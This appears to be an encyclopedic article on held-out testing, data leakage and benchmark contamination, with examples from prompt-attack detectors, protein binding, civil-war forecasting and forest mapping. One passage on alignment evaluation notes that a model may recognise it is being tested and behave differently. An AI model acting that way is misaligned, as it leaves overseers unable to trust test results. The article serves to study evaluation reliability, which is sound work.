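# Out-of-sample validation of learned models in AI safety evaluation when test data resemble training data

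## What a held-out test measures

Out-of-sample validation tests a predictive model on cases not used to build it. The modeller sets aside some of the data, builds the model on the rest, and then counts its errors on the part set aside. This is the standard check in statistics and machine learning, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly. The check works only if the cases set aside differ from the training data in the way that future cases will.

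In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) built detectors, which are classifiers that flag prompts meant to attack or misuse a language model. One was a probe, a small linear classifier whose input is the internal activations of a language model (Llama-3.1-8B) as it processes the prompt. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, some containing attacks and others ordinary questions or emails. On held-out prompts from datasets that had also supplied training prompts, the probe scored an AUC of 0.997. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC pooled over all the datasets fell to 0.912.

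AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (here an attack) than to a randomly chosen negative one (here a harmless prompt). A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. At 0.997 the detector puts about 3 in every 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order, and at 0.912 about 88. The two scores come from slightly different sets of prompts, since only six of the datasets have an official test portion. This explains little of the gap, because ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the datasets together, gives 0.996. The main difference is how the test prompts relate to the training prompts. Both scores are correct measurements, and a user who wants to predict how the detector will do next month has to decide which test, if either, represents next month's prompts.

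### Loss, overfitting and skill

A learned model is a function that an algorithm has chosen using data. It takes an input, such as a prompt or a patient's record, and returns a prediction. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2009) distinguish the algorithm from the model it produces. The algorithm maps any dataset to a function, so running it on different data can produce a different model.

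The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is on one case. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. For quantities, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A model's expected loss is its average loss over all the cases that some process might produce. Arlot and Celisse write the expected loss with a subscript for that process. The subscript is easy to omit, but it matters because expected loss is defined only relative to a distribution of cases.

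The algorithm fits the model to the training set, and the test set is held back to measure the model's errors. (Arlot and Celisse call the test set a validation sample, but machine-learning engineers mostly use that name for a further portion of the data, on which they tune settings.) Error is usually lower on the training set than on the test set. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that noise in the training data influences both the fit and the score, so matching noise that will not recur lowers the measured error. The statistician Bradley Efron named the gap between the two errors "optimism" in 1986.

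A model overfits when it matches accidents of the training data and predicts new cases worse as a result. A curve that can take any continuous shape can pass through every training point, with a training error of zero, and be useless between them. In linear regression with n training cases and noise variance σ², each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/n to the expected squared loss on new cases. Twenty coefficients therefore add about a fifth of the noise variance with 100 training cases, and about a fiftieth with 1,000. Adding coefficients may still reduce the loss overall if they capture something real that a smaller model misses.

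An independent test set removes the optimism of training error, but it uses up data that could have gone into training. Cross-validation is the usual compromise. The modeller divides the data into V parts, commonly five or ten, holds back each part in turn while fitting a model to the others, and averages the V test errors. When each part is a single case, the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each of the V models is trained on fewer cases than the full dataset contains, and Efron and Tibshirani (1997) add that it often has high variability despite its low bias. It also describes the algorithm more than any one model, because the model that goes into use is typically refitted to all the data and is not among the V that the modeller tested.

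An error rate alone does not show whether a model was worth building. For that it needs a baseline, a simple prediction rule such as "no change since last year", the historical mean, or always giving the commonest answer. Skill is the share by which the model's error is lower than the baseline's:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Suppose that 99% of the prompts sent to a chatbot are harmless. A rule that calls every prompt harmless is wrong 1% of the time. A detector that labels 98.5% of prompts correctly is wrong 1.5% of the time, so its skill against that rule is 1 − 1.5/1, or −0.5, even though the rule catches no attacks. The choice of loss therefore matters as much as the choice of baseline. On AUC, the constant rule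 gets 0.5, and the detector may easily score higher.

### Three parts of the error in use

Let P be the process that produced the test cases and Q the process that produces the cases met in use. Write R_P and R_Q for the model's expected loss under each, and R̂ for its average loss on the n cases in the test set. Then

$$R_Q = \hat{R} + (R_P - \hat{R}) + (R_Q - R_P)$$

This is only arithmetic, since the added terms cancel, but it separates quantities that a single test score does not distinguish. R̂ is the measured test error. The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because another n cases from the same process would have given a slightly different score. The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, meaning any difference between the process that produced the data at hand and the one that produces the cases met in use.

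Sampling error is the part that statisticians know how to control. If the test cases are independent draws from P, if the loss lies between 0 and 1, and if the modeller fixed the model before looking at the test set, then an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R} - R_P| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 independent test cases, the measured accuracy is therefore within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, with at least 95% confidence, for any model and subject. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to 1.4 points at 10,000 cases and 0.4 at 100,000. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it has to hold in the worst case. For a detector with accuracy near 95%, the usual binomial approximation gives a margin of about 1.4 points at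 1,000 cases.

The second bracket contains no n, so a larger test set does not shrink it. As the test set grows, the measured error converges to R_P, and if R_Q is different, the tester gets a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Fomin's figures are an example. The 95% interval around the 0.912 runs from 0.911 to 0.915, while the score on familiar datasets is more than 8 points higher. (Hoeffding's bound does not apply directly to AUC, which compares pairs of cases, but sampling error in an AUC also shrinks as the number of cases grows.) No number of additional prompts from the familiar datasets would have revealed the gap.

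Theory doesn't supply a useful limit on the second bracket either. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bracket can be as large as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If P and Q never produce the same case, this distance is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The bracket can also be negative, when the cases met in use are easier than the test cases. Determining its sign or size requires cases from Q or some argument about how Q differs from P.

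A tester can change P by holding out whole datasets, which replaces familiar test prompts with less familiar ones in the hope that these are more like future prompts. The second bracket remains, but it is now the difference between use and the new test. That difference may well be smaller, though nothing guarantees it.

The change also increases sampling error. If the claim is about how a detector performs on a new dataset, the independent units are datasets. Fomin had 17 after merging two related ones. Even if these are generously treated as random draws from a population of datasets, Hoeffding's bound on the average accuracy across that population is about 33 points either way. The narrow interval around 0.912 describes these 17 datasets and doesn't include the uncertainty from which datasets were sampled.

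### From shrinking correlations to cross-validation

Held-out testing grew out of a problem in educational and personnel testing. Psychologists selected pupils or job applicants using regression equations that combined several test scores. They judged an equation by its multiple correlation, which is the correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes. This correlation was lower when the equations were applied to new people. Selmer Larson studied this "shrinkage" in 1931 by dividing a sample at random, building the equation on one part and trying it on the other. His reason was that using an equation ordinarily "involves its use with data other than those from which it was derived" (quoted in de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*).

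One response was to correct the correlation with a formula, though accounts differ on who did this first. De Rooij and colleagues credit Larson with an adjustment, whereas Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, says that Robert Wherry devised the now familiar adjusted coefficient in reaction to Larson's reckless inferences. The formulas required assumptions about the data that were hard to satisfy, so many investigators preferred to test their predictors on a second sample. Paul Horst did so in 1941 when predicting success in marriage, and found that the drop in correlation depended strongly on how he had constructed the predictor.

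By 1950 the Psychometric Society had held a symposium on the subject. Charles Mosier argued there that a separate, independent sample was necessary. To avoid wasting half the data, he proposed fitting on each half and testing on the other. Edward Cureton explained why testing on the original sample misleads, and was an early user of the word "over-fits". He wrote that least squares gives the best possible weight to everything in the sample that helps prediction, and so "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data".

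Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey gave the first clear general statement of leave-one-out cross-validation in 1968. Mervyn Stone then made cross-validation a general method by using it to choose between predictors as well as to assess them. *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2008) describes Geisser as having invented it independently at the same time. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) made it part of a larger complaint that statisticians spent their effort on statements about parameters, which nobody observes, when they should make statements about observables. Arlot and Celisse credit Geisser with the V-part version, an alternative that requires less computation than leaving out one case at a time. De Rooij and colleagues see Mosier's two halves as the same idea with V = 2.

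Stone preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". The opening of his paper contains a good reason for this worry, although he does not press it. He distinguishes a random division of the sample, like Larson's, from a division that the investigator does not control, as in a set of criminological studies where several years could separate the construction sample from the validation sample. Random division gives both parts the same distribution, so it can detect only overfitting. When several years separate the samples, the test also reflects whatever changed between them. Larson's remark about "other data" covers both situations, but his experiment covered only the first, as does cross-validation on shuffled data. Arlot and Celisse explain that cross-validation is so general because it assumes little more than that all the data have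 the same distribution and that the training and test portions are independent.

### Where AI safety evaluation needs such tests

That assumption is doubtful for detectors, trained behaviour, and forecasts about new models, the three areas where AI safety evaluation most needs tests on new cases.

Detectors are the simplest case because they are ordinary classifiers with ordinary training and test sets. Their future cases are unusual, though, because many will come from people trying to evade detection, who partly control how those cases differ from the test data. Fomin points out that even a test on unfamiliar datasets does not measure robustness against attackers who adapt.

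Alignment training is further training meant to make a language model behave acceptably, for example by refusing dangerous requests or answering honestly. Here the model's behaviour is the prediction, and the loss is 1 whenever it misbehaves. A developer can hold back some conversations from training and count the model's failures on them. But a model that behaves well in short conversations like those it was trained on may later be given long tasks with access to tools, and the held-back conversations provide little information about how it will behave on them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The test itself then helps to create the difference between P and Q, a problem with no counterpart in Larson's schoolrooms.

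Forecasts about a new model, such as how often it will misbehave after release, are based on earlier models or on pre-release tests. When a forecasting rule is meant to work on the next model, each past model counts as one independent observation, even if it answered thousands of prompts. With ten past models to check the rule against, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 43 percentage points on the rule's success rate, at 95% confidence. That margin doesn't account for developers building each new model to differ from the last.

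## How test data come to resemble training data

Splitting a dataset at random makes the test cases about as similar to the training cases as the data allow. If future cases will be less similar, part of a model's score can come from information about the test cases that won't be available for future cases. This is usually called leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. Four are failures to separate the training and test sets: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features on both together, and leaving duplicates across the split. A fifth is the use of features that the model should not have. In the remaining three, the test set is drawn from the wrong distribution because it predates some of the training data, shares patients or other units with the training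 data, or is an unrepresentative sample. The last type is leakage only in a loose sense. For example, one autism study left borderline cases out of its test set, which made the test easier but gave the model no information about the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan include this type because it inflates the score as the others do.

### Copies and near-copies

If a case is in both the training and test sets, a model that has memorised its training data will get that case right in the test whether or not the model has learned anything general. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new cases and on every case it has memorised. If a fifth of the test set is copied from the training set, the model's measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. Even a gain this modest can put the worse of two models first, because a flexible model memorises more than a simple one and so gains more from the copies.

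Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but a byte-by-byte comparison misses crops, rotations and recompressed versions of a training image. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page for software that checks datasets, lists these as harder to find, along with separate images that have the same content. Modellers often create copies themselves when a class is rare, by repeating its cases or generating new ones from them (oversampling). If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same case end up in both the training and test sets.

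Whether a test example copied from the training data counts as leakage depends on the model's intended use. If users repeatedly paste the same published attack into a chatbot, a deployed detector will receive prompts that were in its training set, and a test without copies would underestimate its performance.

### Several records from one source

A test set can share information with the training set even if it contains no copies of training cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in histopathology, the microscopic examination of tissue, that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test set included patients who were also in the training set. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients, without learning which features of tissue indicate a mutation.

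A small calculation shows how well. Let the outcome for member i of group j be

$$y_{ij} = u_j + e_{ij}$$

where the group effect u has variance 0.6 and the noise e has variance 0.4, both with mean zero and all independent. The total variance is 1, of which the group effect carries 60%. Suppose that a model has learned only to recognise groups, and that for each group it predicts the average outcome of the ten members in the training set. That average is u_j plus the mean of ten noise terms, and this mean has variance 0.4/10 = 0.04.

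On a random split, each test case comes from a group the model has met. The group effect cancels when the prediction is subtracted from the outcome, which leaves the new member's noise minus the averaged noise of the ten old ones:

$$\text{expected squared error} = 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44$$

R² is skill measured with squared error against a baseline that always predicts the mean outcome. Here the baseline's squared error is the total variance, 1, so R² = 1 − 0.44/1 = 0.56.

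For a new group, the model has no average to look up. Its best prediction is the overall training mean, which is close to zero, so its squared error is about 1 and its R² about 0. (With G training groups, the overall mean has variance 0.64/G, so R² is exactly −0.64/G, or about −0.006 for 100 groups.) A model that instead predicts some training group's average for each new group does worse, with a squared error of 1 + 0.64 and an R² of −0.64.

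If the group effect carries a share ρ of the variance and each group has m members in the training set, the random-split figure is

$$R^2 = \rho - \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

Extra records from the same groups move the test score towards ρ but don't improve the model's performance on new groups. If a laboratory collects more slides from its existing patients, its test score will therefore rise, but its model will remain useless for other patients.

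The 0.56 is still correct for new members of the known groups. A clinic that follows the same patients for years may want that number, and Kapoor and Narayanan count units shared between training and test data as leakage only if the claim concerns cases without the same dependence. Fomin's prompt datasets could act as groups too, because a model that recognises which dataset a prompt came from can often tell whether it is an attack.

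### Data from the future

Ordinary cross-validation splits records into training and test sets at random. If the records are from different dates, the training set then contains cases from after the test cases, and the model can interpolate where a real forecaster would have to extrapolate.

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent, zero-mean random step with variance σ². The best forecast from past values alone is the latest value, which has an expected squared error of σ². If the data are shuffled before they are split, the training set usually contains both neighbours of a test point. The average of those neighbours differs from the test point by half the difference between two steps, so its expected squared error is σ²/2. Shuffling therefore halves the measured error without making the model any better at forecasting future values.

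### Preprocessing before the split

Before fitting a model, people fill in missing values, rescale columns and discard features that look useless. Each of these steps uses something computed from the data, so if they do it before splitting the data into training and test sets, the result depends on the test cases too.

The damage from processing data before setting test cases aside varies greatly with the step. Subtracting a column's average hardly matters, because an average over thousands of cases carries almost no information about any one of them. Selecting features, however, can make pure noise look predictive. If 50 patients each have 5,000 measurements that are all random noise, the best column will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome. A modeller who keeps the best 20 columns and only then sets ten patients aside has chosen columns whose correlation holds partly because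 of those ten. A model fitted to the other 40 will therefore seem to predict the outcomes of those ten, though it would do no better than chance on new patients.

### Features that stand in for the answer

In another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, one input to a model for predicting hypertension was whether the patient took anti-hypertensive drugs. The model could score well by learning that people who take the drugs have hypertension, but that doesn't help with undiagnosed patients. DataEval describes a similar problem with images, in which a targeting system draws markers on the frame after its operator finds a target. A model trained on these frames can learn to detect the markers instead of the targets.

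Holding out whole patients, hospitals or years doesn't expose this error, because the stand-in works equally well in the training and test data, however they are split. Someone who knows the subject has to check whether each feature would be available, with the same meaning, when the model makes a prediction.

### How common leakage is, and the case of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) counted 329 affected papers in a preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and 294 in the journal version a year later. Their latest count, in a May 2024 table on a Princeton University web page of the same title that they maintain, is 648, drawn from 41 papers that document errors in 30 fields. These totals depend on decisions about what to count. For one review of radiology papers, for example, the preprint lists 62 affected papers and the current table lists 16.

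Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The total can't be used to estimate how common errors are across science, since they collected reviews that had found errors. It also doesn't show how much each score was inflated.

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Political scientists had reported that random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression, an older method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which twelve predicted civil war, used a train-test split and came with complete code and data. Four of the twelve contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed an advantage for the complex models. When the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared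 in three of them. In the fourth, by Wang, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the mechanisms. In the test set that Muchlinski and colleagues used, over 95% of the values were missing. They filled the gaps with an imputation model, which estimates missing values from those present, and fitted it to the training and test data together, including the outcomes. The filled-in test values therefore reproduced the training set's correlations between war and the other variables, and the forecasting model used those values to predict war. Wang, and separately Colaresi and Mahmood, reused a dataset that Muchlinski's team had imputed, so their results were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be. Kaufman and colleagues gave their model every variable in a dataset that included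 other researchers' records of civil wars. Without those records, no model beat a baseline that predicts the same outcome as the year before.

Leakage also raised the scores of logistic regression, but the complex models fitted the spurious correlations more easily. The corrected scores may still be somewhat high because two of the four papers had shuffled data from different years together. Kapoor and Narayanan kept the shuffling so that the old and new scores would be comparable, and they noted that researchers disagree about how much it matters.

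### Similar proteins in training and test sets

A similar problem occurs in biochemistry, with much more data and modern neural networks. Drug designers use models to predict how strongly a small molecule (the ligand) binds to a protein. Most of these models are trained on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and tested on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes. No complex is in both sets, but many test complexes are nearly identical to training complexes. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compared every test complex with every training complex on the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the ligand and its position in the protein. It found close matches in the training data, with similar binding strengths, for 49% of the CASF complexes. *Leak Proof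 PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already reorganised the database because of the same problem.

Graber and colleagues built a filtered training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. They removed the 4% of training complexes that resembled test complexes or shared a ligand with them at a similar binding strength, and a further 7.8% that were redundant with one another. They trained models on the original and filtered sets and tested them on the same 285 complexes. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten in the binding constant.

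| Method | Full PDBbind | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS with all protein information removed | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |

Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of 11 on the full data to a factor of 30 on CleanSplit. Its lead over the simple lookup of similar complexes shrank from 0.47 to 0.16, so most of its apparent advantage depended on close matches in the training data. Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model on the full data, but on CleanSplit it came behind both GEMS and a third network, GenScore, whose error rose much less, to 1.362. In the row without protein information, the network receives only the ligand and so cannot be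 modelling how ligand and protein interact, yet it still beat several published models on the full data.

Filtering also shrinks the training set, which could raise the error by itself. Graber and colleagues partly address this by looking at the 144 of the 285 test complexes that had no close match in PDBbind to begin with. GEMS trained on the full data had an error of 1.223 on the whole benchmark but 1.483 on these 144. Training on the smaller CleanSplit reduced the error on the 144 to 1.367, which is hard to explain by the loss of data. GEMS's own resilience to filtering calls for more caution, because its developers reached 1.308 only after they substantially changed the design following a much worse first result, and repeated use of a benchmark can itself inflate scores.

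### Benchmark questions in training text

Developers train language models on text from the web, where researchers also publish benchmarks. Nobody splits the data into training and test sets, so whether a benchmark question was in the training text depends on what the developer collected and filtered. Leakage of benchmark questions into the training text is called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug report, and a model passes if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and developers went on to quote results on it for almost every leading model. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5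 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a judge model checked the strongest cases to confirm that it had not revealed them. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the task. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix, including line numbers.

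This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks were affected or how much the exposure raised scores. The audit's most quoted figure, 59.4%, is the share of tasks found to be faulty among 138 that an earlier model often failed, and it does not measure exposure. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The two defects compound each other because some tests require details that the task never mentions, such as a particular parameter name, which a model that has seen the real fix may know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned the release in which the required parameter had appeared. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

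Developers commonly filter out training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but rephrased versions of its questions often get through, according to research reviewed in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions equivalent in content to benchmark items but worded differently. At realistic rates of contamination, this raised scores on the benchmark's other questions about as much as exact copies did, or more. Training on questions that only covered similar topics gave no such gain. The improvement also did not extend to related benchmarks, so a benchmark behaves rather like a group in the calculation above, in that a model can learn what its questions have in common without getting better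 at the subject.

### Detecting exposure

Anyone with the training text can search it for benchmark items. Outsiders usually have only the model, so they look for signs that it was trained on the benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference compares how well the model predicts the benchmark's text with how well it predicts similar text that was certainly not in its training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates the comparison text artificially. CoDeC first gives the model another example from the same benchmark. This raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar material, so a drop in confidence counts as a sign of exposure.

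*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested all three on 25 models whose exposure was known, and 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One part of the study used samples of benchmark size in 32 cases, half of which had been in training. CoDeC flagged all 32, so it was right half the time. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right, but only because the researchers could supply unseen text from the same distribution. When the comparison text differed in other ways, those differences produced false signs of exposure. An auditor who needs matching unseen text faces much the same difficulty as a modeller who needs a fair test set.

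A negative result can also mean that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate limit. Let e be the difference between a detection method's average score on seen and on unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores, and let m be the number of items checked. Testing at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success and plenty of unseen items for comparison, the smallest exposed fraction that the auditor can detect is about

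$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

For a benchmark of 500 items and a separation of half a standard deviation, the smallest share of exposed items that an audit could reliably detect is 22%. Exposure of one item in ten would probably go unnoticed, because detecting it would take about 2,500 items. The formula is only a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found the sample sizes it prescribes unreliable in all nine set-ups that had passed their validity checks. They also found verbatim exposure easier to detect than paraphrase, so an audit that would catch copied items may miss paraphrased ones, which can raise scores about as much.

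Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a transparent record of the training data is better evidence than any of these tests. The developers of closed models don't publish such a record, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that contamination is hardest to establish for those models. Even a complete record wouldn't cover a model that can search the web during testing, since it may find the questions and their answers there.

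## Ways of splitting data so that the test is independent

Test cases should differ from the training cases about as much as future cases will. In the notation used earlier, the modeller can't change Q, the process that produces the cases seen in use, but the split determines P, and a good split brings R_P close to R_Q. Splitting records at random therefore suits a model for a clinic that follows the same patients for years, but a model meant for new patients should be tested on patients who have no records in the training data.

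Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, turned this rule into a procedure for ecologists, whose records often come from neighbouring places, successive years, the same animals or related species. The modeller first measures how far the dependence extends, for example the distance beyond which two measurements are no more alike than two chosen at random. The modeller then decides whether the model will have to predict for new places, periods or groups, or for new values of the predictors. The data are divided into blocks accordingly, and each block is kept whole during cross-validation. For the final predictions, the modeller can refit the model to all the data or average the models from the separate rounds.

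Roberts and colleagues recommend measuring dependence in the raw data as well as in the model's errors. A flexible model can use its predictors to reproduce the pattern of places or groups in its training data. Its errors then look independent even though it has learned nothing that transfers.

### Groups and domains

To split by group, the modeller labels every record with its source, divides the sources into V parts, and holds out all the records from one part at a time. Where groups are nested, such as visits within patients within hospitals, the right level to hold out is the highest one at which the model will be used on new groups.

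Roberts and colleagues compared ways of splitting satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta to test a model of which habitats the animals prefer. The model seemed outstanding when each elk contributed positions to both the training and test sets. Holding out whole animals lowered the score and made it vary much more between test sets. Keeping animals with overlapping home ranges together lowered it no further, so the researchers concluded that the individual animal was the right unit for splitting the data. Enlarging the groups to see whether the score falls further also works elsewhere, although the score may keep falling because larger groups leave less training data.

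Leave-one-domain-out validation, which Fomin used to test prompt detectors, holds out the coarsest groups. A domain is a body of data collected under its own conditions, such as one hospital's records or one prompt dataset. Each held-out domain's score is worth reporting along with the average, because the spread of these scores is the best available sign of how much a new domain's score might differ. A domain that contains only attacks or only harmless prompts has no AUC of its own, so the tester has to pool the detector's scores on that domain with its scores on other domains.

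### Periods

The usual design for forecasts is the rolling origin, which some forecasting contests in economics use. The modeller picks a date (the origin), fits the model to the data available by then, excluding later revisions, and forecasts the value some number of periods later. The modeller then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. Errors are averaged separately for each forecasting distance, since forecasts a year ahead are usually worse than forecasts a month ahead.

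Many prediction tasks need a gap between the training and test periods. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 90 days of discharge. When the test period starts, nobody knows the full outcome for patients discharged in the previous 90 days, so the training set has to stop 90 days earlier. Otherwise, some training labels would describe events from the test period. A gap can also reproduce delays in deployment. If a model typically goes into use six months after its last training data, the test period should start six months after the training period ends.

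A weaker design holds out blocks of consecutive dates but trains on data from both before and after each block. This reduces the dependence between training and test data, but the model can still interpolate. Take the random walk discussed earlier, with steps of variance σ², and hold out nine consecutive values. If the values on both sides are known, the best guess lies on a straight line between them, and the expected squared error for the k-th missing value is

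$$\frac{k(10-k)}{10}\,\sigma^2$$

This averages 1.83σ² over the nine values. A forecaster who knows only the earlier values has an expected squared error of kσ², which averages 5σ². The error measured in the blocked test is therefore just over a third of the error a real forecaster would make.

### Clusters of similar cases

Molecules and proteins have no label that says which of them count as the same source, but software can calculate how similar any two are. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program that uses these similarities to divide a dataset. For a split π, which assigns each item x to a part π(x), they define leakage as the total similarity between items in different parts:

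$$L(\pi)=\sum_{\{x,x'\}}[\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')]\;\mathrm{sim}(x,x')$$

The square bracket is 1 if the two items are in different parts and 0 otherwise. Putting everything in one part would make L zero, so DataSAIL requires each part to contain roughly its intended share of the data, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. It can require the same of each class, which keeps rare classes from ending up in a single part. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, so DataSAIL looks for a good approximate solution. It first groups similar items into a fixed number of clusters, then assigns whole clusters to parts by integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. This second step gives more weight to similarities between large clusters.

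Some data consist of pairs, such as a drug and a protein it may bind to. To make both members of every test pair unfamiliar, DataSAIL splits the drugs and the proteins separately and discards any pair whose members fall in different parts. For example, if every drug has been measured against every protein, splitting both lists 80 to 20 leaves 64% of the pairs for training and 4% for testing, and discards the other 32%.

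On two collections of molecules, QM8 and Tox21, DataSAIL's splits had less leakage than those of the competing tools. When leakage was lower, model performance generally fell further below its level on random splits. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina's *Addendum* (2026) notes that many of the datasets they used had been published with splits of their own, so a random split was not always the existing standard.

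*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* shows why it helps to split the two members of a pair separately. The study reran four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule, using the models' original split and several stricter ones, and measured performance by AUC.

| Model | Original split | Similar proteins kept together | Each small molecule in one part only | Both proteins and molecules dissimilar |
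|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 0.930 | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.516 |
| ProSmith | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.530 |
| FusionESP | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.724 | 0.543 |
| OmniESI | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.587 | 0.545 |

The four models performed fairly well on unfamiliar proteins but much worse on unfamiliar small molecules, even when the test molecules could still resemble training molecules. On the strictest split they were close to chance. Their accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 72.8%, below the 73.3% achieved by always answering "not interacting".

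DataSAIL splits data to minimise the similarity between the parts, which is appropriate when future cases will be unlike anything in the data. It would give too pessimistic an estimate of the model's performance for chemists who mostly want predictions for close variants of known molecules.

### Places

Nearby places tend to have similar soils, climates and vegetation, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. To allow for it, evaluators can divide the map into blocks and hold out whole blocks for testing, but a test point near the edge of a block may still have a training point close by. A buffered design avoids this by holding out one point at a time and deleting all training points within a chosen radius of it, but this requires training a new model for every test point.

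Roberts and colleagues compared blocks and buffers on simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, in which the model's errors were correlated over about ten cells. They computed the true error by training a model on one landscape and testing it on 99 others. Blocks had to be substantially larger than ten cells to estimate this error well, whereas a buffer as wide as the correlation range was enough.

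In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) applied both designs to maps of forest biomass, which scientists use to estimate how much carbon forests hold. The data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, averaged over one-kilometre squares. A random forest model predicted the biomass of each square from 27 environmental variables, such as rainfall and slope, and nine variables from satellite images.

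In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass was 0.53, and the root-mean-square error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Biomass was correlated over distances of about 120 km, so Ploton and colleagues then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across. When they held out whole clusters, the squared correlation fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the training average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare, so the model reduced that error by about 31% in the first test and 5% in the second.

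They also trained a random forest on only each square's coordinates, and it predicted biomass about as well as the full model. The environmental and satellite variables could in turn predict a square's location to within about 25 km. The full model had probably used these variables mainly as a substitute for location, predicting for each square roughly what the inventories had found nearby. A published world map of soil nematodes, tested with random cross-validation, had a similar weakness. Its reported R² was 0.86, and a model that used only coordinates reached 0.80.

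### Checking how far apart the data are

Ploton and colleagues used the buffered design with 1,000 test squares and radii from 0 to 150 km. The squared correlation was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. They discarded test squares whose environmental conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar climates alone do not explain the decline.

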